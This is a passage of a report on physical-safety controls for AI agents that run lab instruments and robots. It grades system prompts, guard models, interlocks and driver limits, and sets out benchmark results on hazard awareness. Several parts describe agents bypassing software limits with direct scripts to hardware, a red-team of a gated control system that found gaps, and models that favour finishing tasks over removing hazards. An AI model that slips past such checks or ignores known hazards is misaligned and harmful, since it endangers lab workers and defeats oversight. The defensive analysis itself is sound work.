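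The second question is whether the agent can modify or interfere with the safeguard. NIOSH notes that the best engineering controls prevent users from doing either. This is harder to achieve with software agents because many can write and run programs. If a limit exists only inside the tool that an agent normally uses, the agent can get around it with a script that connects directly to the instrument. Du and colleagues recommend a gateway between the agent's computer and the control system that lets the agent change only the settings its task requires, even if the agent's code is changed.

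Software that runs scans at the facility has a single slot for operations that move hardware, so it rejects an agent's command to move a motor during a scan. This safeguard does not depend on the agent's restraint, but it covers only commands that pass through that software. A program with a direct connection to the hardware can still interrupt the scan. The answer to the second question therefore depends on the whole installation.

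The third question is about evidence. Raheemy and colleagues report that the UK's Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors reserves the word "barrier" for a control reliable enough to serve as a primary defence. It calls procedures, warning signs and training "safeguards", which support barriers but can't replace them. The institute gives no threshold for reliability, but conventional safety engineering has methods for setting one. As Feng and colleagues describe, it identifies hazards systematically and assigns each safety function an integrity level, a grade of how dependable it must be. For an interlock, engineers can draw on failure records for similar switches, analyse the circuit, and open the gate to check that the press stops.

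Testing a model is also possible, and the basic calculation is simple. If a safeguard fails with probability p on each occasion, its chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough passes to bring this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which for small p gives n ≈ 3 / p

Showing that a model misses fewer than one hazard in a thousand would take about 3,000 tests without a miss, which a laboratory with a simulator could run. But the result would only cover requests that resemble the tests, and future requests may not. Ziosi and colleagues cite evidence that language models tend to be less safe in languages with little training text, whereas an interlock works the same whatever language the chemist types in. They also mention a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks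 on recent models from seven companies. Benchmarks can measure hazard awareness on a set of scenes, but a good score doesn't carry over to a different kind of scene or automatically apply to the model's next version.

A safeguard that fails the third question today might pass it in a few years. Feng and colleagues point to a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI from the international standards bodies, so engineers are at least trying to extend their methods to learned components. Better methods of proof would not change the answers to the first two questions.

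### Direct controls on a building site

Construction safety researchers have a similar test. Under the definition Raheemy and colleagues give, a "direct control" must meet three conditions. It targets a specific source of high energy. It effectively reduces exposure to that source when people install, verify and use it properly. It also keeps working when someone makes an unintentional mistake unrelated to the installation or working of the control itself. A machine guard is an "absolute" direct control because it removes the exposure entirely, while a seat belt is a "mitigating" one because it reduces the energy that reaches the person.

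The last condition closely matches the first question above, with the model in place of the worker. The two tests differ on the seat belt, which counts as a direct control because it works when properly used, even though a driver has to fasten it every time. A safeguard that an agent has to switch on for every task would fail the second question.

The construction test also covers only unintentional errors. An agent might bypass a check because a direct connection is the quickest way to finish its task, and whether that counts as an error depends on the definition. Asking whether the agent can bypass the check avoids guessing at its reasons.

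The energy condition is less useful in a laboratory. Raheemy and colleagues cite research that links serious injuries and deaths to energies above 1,500 joules. A 20-kilogram robot arm moving at 2 metres per second has only 40 joules of kinetic energy (½ × 20 × 2²), yet it can drive a glass pipette into someone's eye. Joules are also a poor measure of how dangerous a toxic gas is.

When no direct control can handle a construction hazard, the Construction Safety Research Alliance's *High Energy* requires at least two alternative controls from different categories. The categories are physical obstacles, dedicated monitoring and visual reminders. The guidance describes these controls as a placeholder until a direct control is possible. An installer facing a problem like sepsis treatment could apply the same principle by combining the model's training with a person's review. Two written warnings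 to the same model would not meet the requirement, because they are the same kind of control.

### The test applied to ten safeguards

The table assumes that the agent cannot change drivers, wiring or access settings. If it can, the answer to the second question changes for the driver limit.

| Safeguard | Holds when the model misjudges? | Can the model skip or alter it? | Can engineers show its strength? | Result |
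|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt (standing written instructions) | No | Yes, by not following it | No | Administrative |
| Safety training | No | Yes, by acting against it | Not yet | Administrative |
| Filtered training data | Only for harms that need the missing knowledge | Yes, if it can look the knowledge up | Not yet | Partial elimination |
| Guard model on every command | If the guard judges correctly | No | Not yet | Engineered stop, fallible judgement |
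| Safety check the agent may call | Only if the agent calls it | Yes | Yes for a fixed check, but not for its use | Administrative |
| Human approval before hardware moves | If the person notices | No | Only for the stop | Engineered stop, administrative judgement |
| Limit in the device driver | Yes, for the quantity it limits | No | Yes | Engineering |
| Hardwired interlock | Yes | No | Yes | Engineering |
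| Emergency stop | Once someone presses it | No | Yes for the circuit, but not for the person | Engineering device, administrative use |
| Absent actuator | Yes | No | Yes, by inspection | Elimination |

Safety training is the row most open to dispute. It resembles design because a developer builds it into the model before anyone uses it, and some of it is harder to override than a system prompt. But it has no separate mechanism that could stop a bad command, as it works only through the model's outputs, which are what need checking. A press's gate, by contrast, is a separate part from the die, so it can hold when the die comes down at the wrong moment.

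Filtering chemical knowledge out of a model's training data can make deliberate misuse harder, but it may also reduce protection against ordinary laboratory accidents. A model that has never learned how to make a toxic gas is less useful to someone who wants to make it on purpose. It also cannot warn a chemist who is about to mix two liquids that give off the gas.

A program that checks whether a robot arm's planned movement would hit anything can be either kind of control. If the agent decides when to run the check, it is administrative, however accurate it is. If the arm's controller runs it before every movement and blocks any movement that fails, it is an engineering control. NIOSH's guidance lists limits on access to machinery and adjustments to line speed as administrative controls, because they normally depend on people following them. They become engineering controls when driver software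 enforces them on an agent.

Du and colleagues recommend human approval for consequential or irreversible actions. Approval combines two safeguards that are easy to confuse. The wait can be an engineering control, because installers can make it physically impossible for a valve to open until someone presses a button. Whether that person pays attention before pressing it is beyond the installers' control, so that part is administrative. A guard model has the same structure, with a second model's judgement in place of the person's.

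A safeguard can pass the test and still leave some hazards uncovered. A speed limit on the arm passes on all three questions but does nothing about the acetone. Feng and colleagues warn that safeguards that check only text do not verify whether a movement suits the robot's joints, hardware or surroundings. An installer can use the result in the last column to judge how far to rely on a safeguard for the hazards it covers, but still has to list the hazards it leaves out.

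### Where the comparison with workers fails

Calling a model's hazard awareness "administrative" compares the model to a worker, but a model has some advantages over a worker. It doesn't get tired, and a developer who corrects a dangerous behavior can update every copy at once, while a factory has to retrain its workers one group at a time and train each new employee from the start.

In other ways a model is at a disadvantage. A worker who has seen acetone catch fire will probably remember it, but a model usually carries nothing from one session to the next unless other software stores a record. Those records can be wrong, so Du and colleagues want experts to review proposed lessons before they enter an agent's shared knowledge. A model can also send commands to several devices at the same moment, which no single worker could do, and the results on real instruments can be unpredictable. Du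 and colleagues therefore recommend software that marks a busy instrument as unavailable and rejects further commands to it.

The most important difference is that copies of a model share the same errors. If one chemist in a hundred misreads an unusual label, a colleague will probably read it correctly, but if a model misreads it, another copy that sees the same picture will probably misread it too, and so may the copies in every other laboratory that uses the model. Workplaces often have one person check another's work. Using one copy of a model to check another can lose most of the benefit of a second check, because an error they share is a common-cause failure, a single error that defeats several safeguards at once. A laboratory that wants an independent check on its model needs something likely to fail for different reasons, such as a chemist who looks at the vial or a temperature limit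 that does not depend on the label.

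## Measuring how well a model recognises and avoids physical hazards

The benefit of a model's hazard awareness depends mainly on u, the share of hazardous requests on which the model stops. Several research groups have tried to measure something close to u by giving models tasks that contain a hazard and counting how often the models avoid it.

### Why some hazards need a model to recognise them

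*EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes a houseplant on a windowsill with a power strip directly below it. Moving the power strip is safe, but watering the plant may send water into a live socket. A speed or force limit on a robot's arm will not prevent this, because the arm moves the same way whether or not a power strip is under the plant.

Whether a plan is safe also depends on who is present. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot asked to put down a knife while a child is nearby. The robot can carry out the request by leaving the knife on the table or shutting it in a drawer, but only the drawer keeps it away from the child.

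No installer could list every such case in advance. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report from Google DeepMind, calls these common-sense constraints "innumerable" and "long-tail", meaning that there are a great many of them but each is rare. One of the injury records on which the company based its tests describes a three-year-old who had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. A fence can keep people away from a factory robot, but a robot in a home shares a room with the child and the pill case. Robots are also becoming more mobile. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a humanoid that walks to a table, picks up a watering can and carries it to a shelf.

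This is a good argument for having some hazard awareness, which matters most where nobody could have written a check beforehand. The argument covers fewer hazards than it first seems to, because ordinary software can handle some of them, as with the barcoded vials. Zhang and colleagues found that safe plans for physical dangers typically add a sensor check or adjust a setting, and an installer could make many such checks compulsory. Choi and colleagues left collisions out of their guard model's scope because motion planning should handle them.

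### How developers produce hazard awareness

Developers use training, written instructions, reasoning before action and separate guard models, often together. These are all administrative controls, though a guard model can have an engineered stop attached.

Google DeepMind built ASIMOV, a set of questions for training and testing models on safety. Each question shows or describes a situation, and the model's judgment of whether it is safe is compared with people's judgments. According to *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the company trained Gemini Robotics-ER, its reasoning model for robots, on such questions. The trained model did about as well as the general-purpose Gemini 2.0 Flash, both on pictures and on situations from real injury reports. The extra training made little difference on those tests, perhaps because the general model could already handle most of what they covered.

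Written instructions can take the form of a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) compared many constitutions and found that amending them automatically could bring models' answers closer to people's judgements. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues instead trained models to reason before answering, which gave the best results so far on ASIMOV-2.0, their harder version of the benchmark.

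ASIMOV-2.0 covers injuries, videos of developing risks, and limits specific to a particular robot, such as how much force it may use. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all broke at least 30% of the constraints when they had to consider the robot's limits, the physics and the image together. Jindal and colleagues hope that closing such gaps will let AI systems meet the standards that grade safety functions by reliability.

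Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* reports that the model keeps to physical safety constraints substantially better than earlier generations, and Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports further gains in following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. The company released ER 2 in July 2026 with a test called ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether the model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is unsure. In November the company released a new model for controlling movement, which Parada (2026) presents in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety.

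Google DeepMind proposes to combine models' awareness of hazards with other safeguards. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes models that trigger lower-level safety systems, for instance to avoid collisions, and Parada describes combining "traditional physical safety measures" with AI safety frameworks. Gemini Robotics ER 2 can bring a robot to a safe stop when someone comes too close, but the model has to detect the person and decide to call a safety tool each time. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says that its models' ability to stop for people "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". An installer who needs a stop that works every time has to get it from other equipment, such as the motion safeguards described in a later section.

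### Planning ability and safety awareness in DESPITE

Zhang and colleagues built DESPITE, a benchmark of 12,279 robot tasks, to test whether models that plan well also plan safely. They wrote each task in a formal planning language, listing the objects, the facts about the scene and the actions available to the robot. In the knife task, one of the facts is that a child is near the table, and the model has to infer why that matters.

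A separate program then checks the plan against rules that the model never sees. It keeps a danger count, d, which starts at zero. For each action aᵢ in a plan of n actions:

dᵢ = dᵢ₋₁ + δ if aᵢ is dangerous in the current state, and dᵢ = dᵢ₋₁ otherwise

Here δ is the amount the dangerous action adds to the count. For example, putting the knife on the table adds to the count if a child is near. A plan is safe if it reaches the goal and the count, dₙ, is still zero. The same plan always gets the same verdict, which is an advantage over benchmarks that use another AI model as the judge.

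A language model created the tasks from household planning benchmarks, a database of social norms and injury records from American emergency departments. Human reviewers then rejected about a third of the tasks that had passed the automatic checks. A typical task takes about five actions, with one extra action needed to do it safely.

The researchers tested 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks. They measured planning ability (F) as the share of plans that reach the goal, safe or not, and safety awareness (SI) as the share that avoid every danger, workable or not. To score the safety of a plan that wouldn't work, the program treats each action as possible and checks whether any would cause harm. The table shows some of the results.

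| Model | Planning ability (F) | Safety awareness (SI) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 99.5% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, with reasoning | 99.3% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, without reasoning | 51.5% | 46.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 52.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.5% | 41.4% |

Among the 18 open models, planning ability ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, but safety awareness only from 38% to 57%. A model ten times larger typically scored 27 points higher on planning but less than 5 points higher on awareness. Three proprietary reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two at the top of the table, scored between 71% and 81% on awareness. Neither reasoning nor proprietary training explains their lead by itself. Open models that reason scored no higher than 57%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, which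 are proprietary but were tested without reasoning, scored 50% and 55%. The companies publish too little about their training to show what made the difference.

The share of tasks that a model completes safely, S, is close to the product of the two scores:

S ≈ F × SI

Suppose a model produces working plans for half its tasks, and half of those plans avoid danger. Out of 100 tasks, it completes 25 safely and 25 dangerously, and fails at the other 50. If its developer makes the planning perfect but leaves its awareness of danger unchanged, the model completes 50 tasks safely and 50 dangerously. This doubles both its safety score and the number of dangerous plans a robot could carry out.

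Something similar happened with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Turning on reasoning raised the share of tasks it completed safely from about 19% to 56%, but also raised the share it completed dangerously from about 33% to 43%. (Multiplying its scores without reasoning gives 24% rather than 19%, so the formula is only approximate.) Anyone choosing a planner should therefore look at the number of dangerous plans as well as the number of safe ones. A plan that fails can also cause harm, because a robot may carry out several steps before reaching one it can't do.

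Irrelevant options also reduced awareness. When the researchers added between 2 and 64 useless actions to the robot's list of available actions, awareness fell by an average of 11 points across seven models. GPT-5-mini still planned almost perfectly but lost 24 points of awareness. A laboratory agent may have a long list of instruments and commands. Limiting that list to what the task needs could make the agent safer, because it removes some harmful actions and may help the model judge the rest.

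Models also did worse when the danger was to surrounding objects rather than people, and when it was social rather than physical. Some of the dangers are minor, such as a robot salting a dish without checking how salty it already is, or another interrupting a church service. So although Gemini 3 Pro Preview produced dangerous plans for about 28% of these tasks, many of those plans would have hurt nobody.

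Zhang and colleagues expect real robots to fail more often than the models did, because robots also have to interpret what their cameras see. This is plausible for tasks of the same difficulty. But the researchers chose the 1,044 tasks because a panel of seven models had found them hard, and ordinary work probably includes many easier ones.

### From recognising a hazard to acting on it

A model may answer a question about a hazard correctly and still ignore the hazard while doing a job. *SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated kitchens with 11 models from the Gemini, Gemma and Qwen families. The kitchens contained six kinds of added hazard, such as a fire risk at the stove or a phone in a sink where the robot was about to wash a knife. In one test, a model looked at the scene and said whether it contained a hazard. In the other, the same model had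 to choose the next action in a household job. It passed this second test if it chose the one action that removed the hazard and correctly labelled that action's purpose.

Given pictures and an accurate written description of the scene, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 92.5% of the hazards and removed 60.1%, while Qwen 3 VL 32B recognised 57.2% and removed 19.7%. With pictures alone, Gemini recognised 52.5% and removed 33.1%. Gemini's figures are less certain than the others because the researchers tested it on only 100 examples, due to the cost.

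When there was no hazard, Qwen 3 VL 32B chose the expected next action 81% of the time, so a general inability to plan does not explain the gap. When it should have dealt with a hazard, most of its wrong choices were steps towards finishing the task. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues conclude that the models prioritise finishing the task over dealing with hazards. The gap may be somewhat smaller than the comparison suggests, because naming a hazard in an open answer is easier than choosing the single action that counts as correct. Nearly all the models also reported hazards in more than half of the scenes that had none. A model that reports hazards this often will identify some correctly even if it understands little about the scene.

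*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with nine models and longer jobs. The models first judged single actions, such as wiping a stove burner, which is dangerous only if the burner is hot. Gemini 3 Pro caught 99.2% of the unsafe actions but also rejected 23% of the safe ones. Qwen3-32B had the best overall accuracy, 92.6%. The models then planned 243 household tasks, such as boiling a potato, in homes with an average of 12 potential hazards each. A simulator checked for hazards at each step and again at the end, to catch any the robot had left behind, such as a stove still on.

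Farag and colleagues tried several kinds of help with planning. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed without causing any hazard.

| Model | Ordinary examples | Examples of safe plans | Ordinary examples and safety guidelines | Safe examples and guidelines | The same, plus a review of its own plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36 | 58 | 67 | 76 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26 | 49 | 45 | 53 | 64 |
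| GPT-5-mini | 25 | 44 | 43 | 53 | 48 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 | 31 | 17 | 31 | 31 |

Farag and colleagues read the results as a large gap between recognising hazards and planning safely. Part of that gap comes from the number of hazards in each task. If a model handles each hazard correctly with probability q, independently of the others, it handles all 12 correctly with probability q¹². For q = 0.992, Gemini's score on single unsafe actions, this is about 0.91, so even a model that applied everything it knew would mishandle at least one hazard in about 9% of tasks. Gemini's plans were free of hazards in 37% of tasks with ordinary examples and in 85% with all the help, counting plans that were safe but didn't finish the task. The calculation is rough, because a plan need not run into every hazard in the home, but it suggests that most of Gemini's failures came from not applying what it knew until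 someone prompted it.

Written instructions therefore helped the stronger models a great deal, much more than lectures and courses helped workers in the injury studies, but Qwen3-32B gained almost nothing from guidelines alone. The guidelines also summarised the hazards in the test. A laboratory's instructions will help most with hazards their author foresaw, but the argument for relying on awareness was that nobody can foresee every hazard.

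More caution can also mean that a model completes fewer tasks. When GPT-5-mini reviewed its own plans, the share free of hazards rose from 61% to 70%, but the share that achieved the goal fell from 80% to 61%. Several models missed more of the "high" severity cases, such as switching on a microwave with a sponge inside, than of other cases. Even with help, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 triggered about 15% of these high-severity hazards.

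### Laboratory tasks in LABSHIELD

Kitchen hazards are a poor guide to laboratory hazards, because the dangerous object in a laboratory may be a clear liquid in a clear flask. For *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) recorded scenes at a real workbench, sink and fume hood with a robot's head, torso and wrist cameras. They used these scenes to build 164 tasks based on the OSHA standard for laboratories, and sorted the tasks into four levels of danger. At the third level the robot should stop and alert someone, and at the fourth it should refuse the task.

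The researchers tested 33 models with multiple-choice questions and with open-ended questions that required a model to identify the unsafe factors, explain the danger and propose a plan. Scores were 32% lower on average on the open-ended questions. Models with similar multiple-choice scores could also behave very differently. GPT-4o scored 73.2% and a model from MiniMax scored 72.4%, but GPT-4o underestimated the danger in 29% of the high-risk tasks and the MiniMax model in 69%.

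Gemini 3 Pro was the best model on the high-risk tasks, underestimating the risk of 23% of them. GPT-5.2 underestimated 33%, while people with relevant training underestimated 5.5%. Models built specially for robots did no better than general ones, and RoboBrain 2.5 underestimated 69%. Judging by the percentages, there were only about 70 high-risk tasks, so Gemini's true rate on tasks like these could plausibly be from about 13% to 33%. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the gap between models and people is probably real.

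One cause was poor perception. Maps of the image areas the models relied on showed that they concentrated on solid, high-contrast objects and neglected transparent glassware. Sharper pictures helped them recognise glassware and hazard symbols, and wrist cameras gave them useful close-up detail. An installer can therefore improve a model's awareness without changing the model, by fitting better cameras and using large, opaque labels. Stating the safety rules in the prompt also helps, as performance fell substantially when the researchers removed them.

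LABSHIELD's results also show why the scoring method matters. When GPT-4o judged its own plans, it gave them an average of 78 out of 100 for being workable and safe, but only 33% of them matched the experts' plans. For the human participants, the two figures were nearly the same, at 88 out of 100 and 85%. The large gap for GPT-4o suggests that the judge was too lenient, although some plans that differ from an expert's may still be safe.

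### Guard models, missed hazards and false alarms

If a model neglects hazards because it is focused on a task, a second model without a task might catch them. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues gave the planner a report from a separate copy of the same model that only looked for hazards. With the report, Qwen 3 VL 32B removed 33% of hazards, up from 20%. The share rose from 1% to 71% for misused appliances but fell from 71% to 44% for fire hazards.

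Choi and colleagues trained a dedicated guard model, EMBGuard. Given a picture of the scene and a proposed action, it identifies whether the action is risky, the type of risk, and the objects responsible. To train it, they generated 15,100 pairs of pictures and actions. Some showed a hazard with an action that would trigger it, and others showed the same hazard with a harmless action, or the same action with the hazard removed. This should teach the model to respond to the combination of hazard and action, so that it flags watering a plant above a power strip but not moving the strip. The larger of its two versions has 4 billion parameters and takes about 0.7 seconds to check an action.

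The larger version of Choi and colleagues' small model correctly judged 54.3% of 329 photographs of real scenes, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.1 and 58.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The small model is competitive with the large ones, as Choi and colleagues say, but none of them did well. A guard that called everything risky would have scored 54.4%, because 179 of the photographs showed risky actions. People scored 85.6% on a sample of the same test. Most of the models' errors were false alarms, and Gemini 2.5 Pro called 83% of the harmless cases risky.

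The researchers also ran the guards step by step through 59 simulated household tasks, each with one risky step. The rates below for missed steps come from combining the published figures.

| Guard model | Risky steps missed | Safe steps wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| EMBGuard, 4 billion parameters | 28% | 38.5% |
| Qwen-3-VL-32B | 29% | 34% |
| GPT-5.1 | 36% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12% | 57% |

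About 16 of every 100 steps were risky. EMBGuard flagged about 11 of those and about 32 of the 84 safe ones, so roughly three in four of its alarms were false. Risky steps should be much rarer in a well-run laboratory. If only 1 step in 100 were risky and the error rates stayed the same, EMBGuard would raise more than 50 false alarms for every real one. A chemist who had to review every alarm would probably start approving flagged steps without looking, or turn EMBGuard off.

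A correct alarm is also more useful if its explanation is right. Choi and colleagues passed the guards' reports to other models, which had to choose how to respond to the danger. These models chose correctly 90% of the time when the report had both the type of risk and the hazard right, but 28% of the time when it had both wrong. In the simulated tasks, EMBGuard named the correct hazard in about a quarter of the cases it was scored on.

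EMBGuard can judge only what is in the picture, so it would miss a lit stove outside the camera's view. It also needs a written description of each action, which a vision-language-action model may not produce. Choi and colleagues did not test it on a physical robot. EMBGuard is built on a Qwen model, so if the agent is too, the guard may well miss some of the same hazards.

A guard model that catches 72% of risky steps would still prevent many accidents if it could stop the robot and people took its alarms seriously. With these error rates, it would work best on a few consequential actions, such as opening a gas valve, where a false alarm does much less harm than a missed hazard.

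### From benchmark scores to injuries

On all four benchmarks, the models missed many hazards, and their knowledge of hazards was better than their behaviour. The newest models tested were from the generation of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and companies have released stronger ones since, so the exact figures will date quickly.

Even an up-to-date score would not give an injury rate. The expected number of injuries in a month is roughly:

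injuries = N × h × m × c

A benchmark estimates only the share of hazards that a model fails to avoid. The number of injuries also depends on how many actions the agent takes, what share of them are hazardous, and how likely a failure is to injure someone. Suppose a laboratory's agent takes 10,000 actions a month, 0.5% of them are hazardous, and the model fails to avoid 20% of the hazards. That makes 10 failures a month. If one in 100 failures injures someone, the laboratory can expect an injury about every ten months. If an enclosure reduces that chance to one in 10,000, the laboratory can expect an injury about every 83 years, with the same model and the same benchmark score.

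The value of m will also differ between a test and a real laboratory. A benchmark's developers choose its mix of hazards, which need not match how often each hazard occurs. Several of these benchmarks draw on American emergency-department records, which describe accidents to people, often at home, and leave out occasions when someone avoided an injury. A robot may cause accidents that people rarely cause, such as crushing a flask because it misjudged its grip. Farag and colleagues warn that their benchmark does not certify that an agent is ready for use, since it leaves out errors in perception and movement.

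An installer can estimate m better by testing the model on the laboratory's own glassware, labels and typical requests, but a short test provides little evidence. If a model made no mistakes on LABSHIELD's 70 or so high-risk tasks, the installer could conclude only that it probably misses fewer than about 4% of such hazards, by the 3 / p rule from the previous section.

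## Removing hazards and capabilities before the agent is switched on

Testing a model gives evidence only about how often it fails to avoid a hazard. Before the agent runs, an installer can reduce the number of hazards it meets and the chance that a failure hurts someone. These reductions don't depend on how well the model performs.

### Tasks, people and materials

The first step in the hierarchy is to check whether anyone needs the task. A chemist who asks for a vial at 80 °C may only want a solid to dissolve faster, and stirring it at room temperature might be enough. If so, the laboratory can take the heater off the bench, and the agent can't start a fire with it by misreading a label.

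A laboratory that needs the work done can still give the agent only part of it. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Toronto, where an agent helped compare six oxidants for making a dye. A researcher approved limits on the measuring method, the injection volume, the number of injections and the samples allowed. Within those limits, the agent chose which samples to send to the measuring instrument and interpreted the results, but it had no authority to mix chemicals.

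The next choice is to arrange the work so that nobody has to be near the equipment. A robot arm that moves only while its room is empty can't hit anyone, though it can still break glass. Agents make this arrangement easier because they can work for long periods without instructions. The Toronto agent once went 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from a researcher, during which it submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results. People still have to refill solvents and clear jams, though, and a rule against entering the room is only an administrative control. Moving the solvent bottles outside the room removes one reason to go in.

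Smaller quantities limit the damage when something goes wrong. Ten millilitres of acetone evaporate into about 3.3 litres of vapour at room temperature. The vapour can burn once it makes up about 2.5% of the air, so that much acetone could make roughly 130 litres of air flammable. With 0.2 millilitres, it would be less than 3 litres. Each of the Toronto reactions had a total volume of 0.2 millilitres, and all 28 together came to about a teaspoon. Working at this scale has few drawbacks when the aim is to compare oxidants, but a laboratory that has to produce ten grams of the dye can't do it.

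Changing the material can reduce performance much more. In the Toronto experiment, the best oxidant was potassium permanganate, which can set fire to some organic liquids on contact. No other oxidant gave more than about 8% of permanganate's product signal, and hydrogen peroxide gave about 1% or less. The researchers tried each condition in only one well, but on these figures a laboratory that ruled out permanganate for safety would lose more than nine-tenths of its product.

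A substitute can also bring its own hazard, as carbon tetrachloride did when it replaced naphtha. A heater at 80 °C would boil acetone but not dimethyl sulfoxide, which boils at 189 °C. However, dimethyl sulfoxide passes through skin and can carry dissolved chemicals with it.

### A slower arm or a lighter one

For a moving robot, substitution means less speed or less mass. The energy of a moving object is:

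E = ½mv²

Here m is the moving mass in kilograms and v is the speed in metres per second. The table applies the formula to the 20-kilogram arm from an earlier section, treating all of it as moving at the same speed.

| Change | Moving mass | Speed | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 kg | 2 m/s | 40 J |
| Half the mass | 10 kg | 2 m/s | 20 J |
| Half the speed | 20 kg | 1 m/s | 10 J |
| Both | 10 kg | 1 m/s | 5 J |

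Halving an arm's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter, while halving its mass only cuts the energy in half, because the formula squares the speed. Slowing the arm is also usually cheaper, since a lighter arm means buying a different robot, but every movement takes twice as long at half speed. The moving mass includes whatever the arm carries. A 10-kilogram arm with a 5-kilogram load has 30 joules at full speed instead of 20, so much of the gain from using a lighter arm is lost.

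Fitting a motor and gears that can't exceed 1 metre per second removes the arm's ability to move faster, whereas someone can later raise a speed limit set in software. However, gearing the same motor down to half the speed lets it push about twice as hard, so the arm would strike more gently but could crush a trapped hand with more force. If the arm carries glass pipettes, fitting blunt plastic tips may do more good than slowing it further.

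### Two ways to withhold a dangerous instrument

Some hazards have to stay because the experiment needs them, but the installer can deny the agent the means to set them off. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory at Duke University that uses electric fields to hold single charged atoms and molecules in a vacuum. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 writes the code that runs the experiment, but the laboratory withholds two especially hazardous pieces of equipment from the agent.

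The gas doser is a valve that lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber to react with a trapped calcium ion. The valve and its high-voltage line are part of the control system that the agent writes code for. Software outside the model simulates each script before it runs and fails any script that would operate the doser, because the operators have marked it as denied.

The other is the oven that supplies atoms to the trap. It runs from a bench power supply on a separate serial cable, outside the real-time control system. The checking software has no record of the oven, and the agent has no tool that reaches it.

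The doser stays shut only if the entry that denies it is correct, every script passes through the check, and the simulation shows what the script would do on the real equipment. Wang and colleagues found weaknesses in the last two conditions when they attacked a copy of their system at another laboratory. The simulation does not reproduce every feature of the device drivers, so it may miss some of a command's effects. A scan of the agent's files can also run a new script before anyone has reviewed it. The researchers have left this route open for now because closing it would slow the agent down.

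The oven needs none of this software to stay off, as long as nobody gives the agent a route to it. An inspector can confirm that by following the cable from the oven's power supply. If the cable ended at a computer where the agent's code could run, a script might send commands to the power supply directly, even though the agent had no official tool for it. Connecting the supply to a separate computer would close that route, and a supply controlled only by a manual knob would leave the agent no route.

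### Named commands instead of code

The Duke agent can write almost any program and relies on the check to stop the harmful ones. A stricter design gives the agent a fixed list of commands. *PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes software that does this for automated laboratories. Engineers write a driver for each instrument and choose which of its functions become named commands, such as moving to a position or dispensing a volume. The agent looks up the commands, arranges them into a procedure and fills in the numbers, but it cannot rewrite the drivers during an experiment.

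An engineer can remove a capability by not writing a command for it. If a heater's driver offers only "warm to 40 °C", the agent cannot request 80 °C. The remaining commands can still do harm, and Ren and colleagues do not claim that every command is safe.

The restriction also depends on where the driver runs. PUDA can run the agent and the drivers on one computer, which its developers suggest for testing. An agent with a terminal on that computer might be able to edit the driver's files unless its account lacks permission. For routine use, Ren and colleagues recommend running each driver on a computer close to its instrument.

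*La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a similar choice for a chemistry robot. The robot's existing software assumed that a person was present. Opening it to a remote agent would have meant sharing a desktop or letting the agent run any code on the computer that controls syringe pumps, gas lines and a light-driven reactor. The developers instead built a small service that lets the agent request a set-up, submit experimental conditions and collect results.

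Many installers give an agent more capabilities than it needs. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an agent typically has access to all its tools whether or not the current task needs them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests that developers are tempted to supply many tools at the start because agents are valued for their flexibility.

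Models do not reliably choose the least powerful tool that will do the job. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which models often picked a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do, especially after a temporary failure. A laboratory instrument that occasionally times out would produce many such failures. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) proposes instructions and further training, which may help but still leave the choice with the model. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) proposes showing the agent a high-risk tool only when the task requires it and someone has authorised it. A heater could then be available to the agent for one approved job and hidden the rest of the day.

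### Removing knowledge from the model

Developers can also try to remove dangerous knowledge by filtering the training data, which Ziosi and colleagues liken to inherently safe design. This works well for some subjects. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents that contained several terms associated with dangerous biology. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The models lacked much of the targeted knowledge but did as well on unrelated tests as models trained on unfiltered data. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them the subject.

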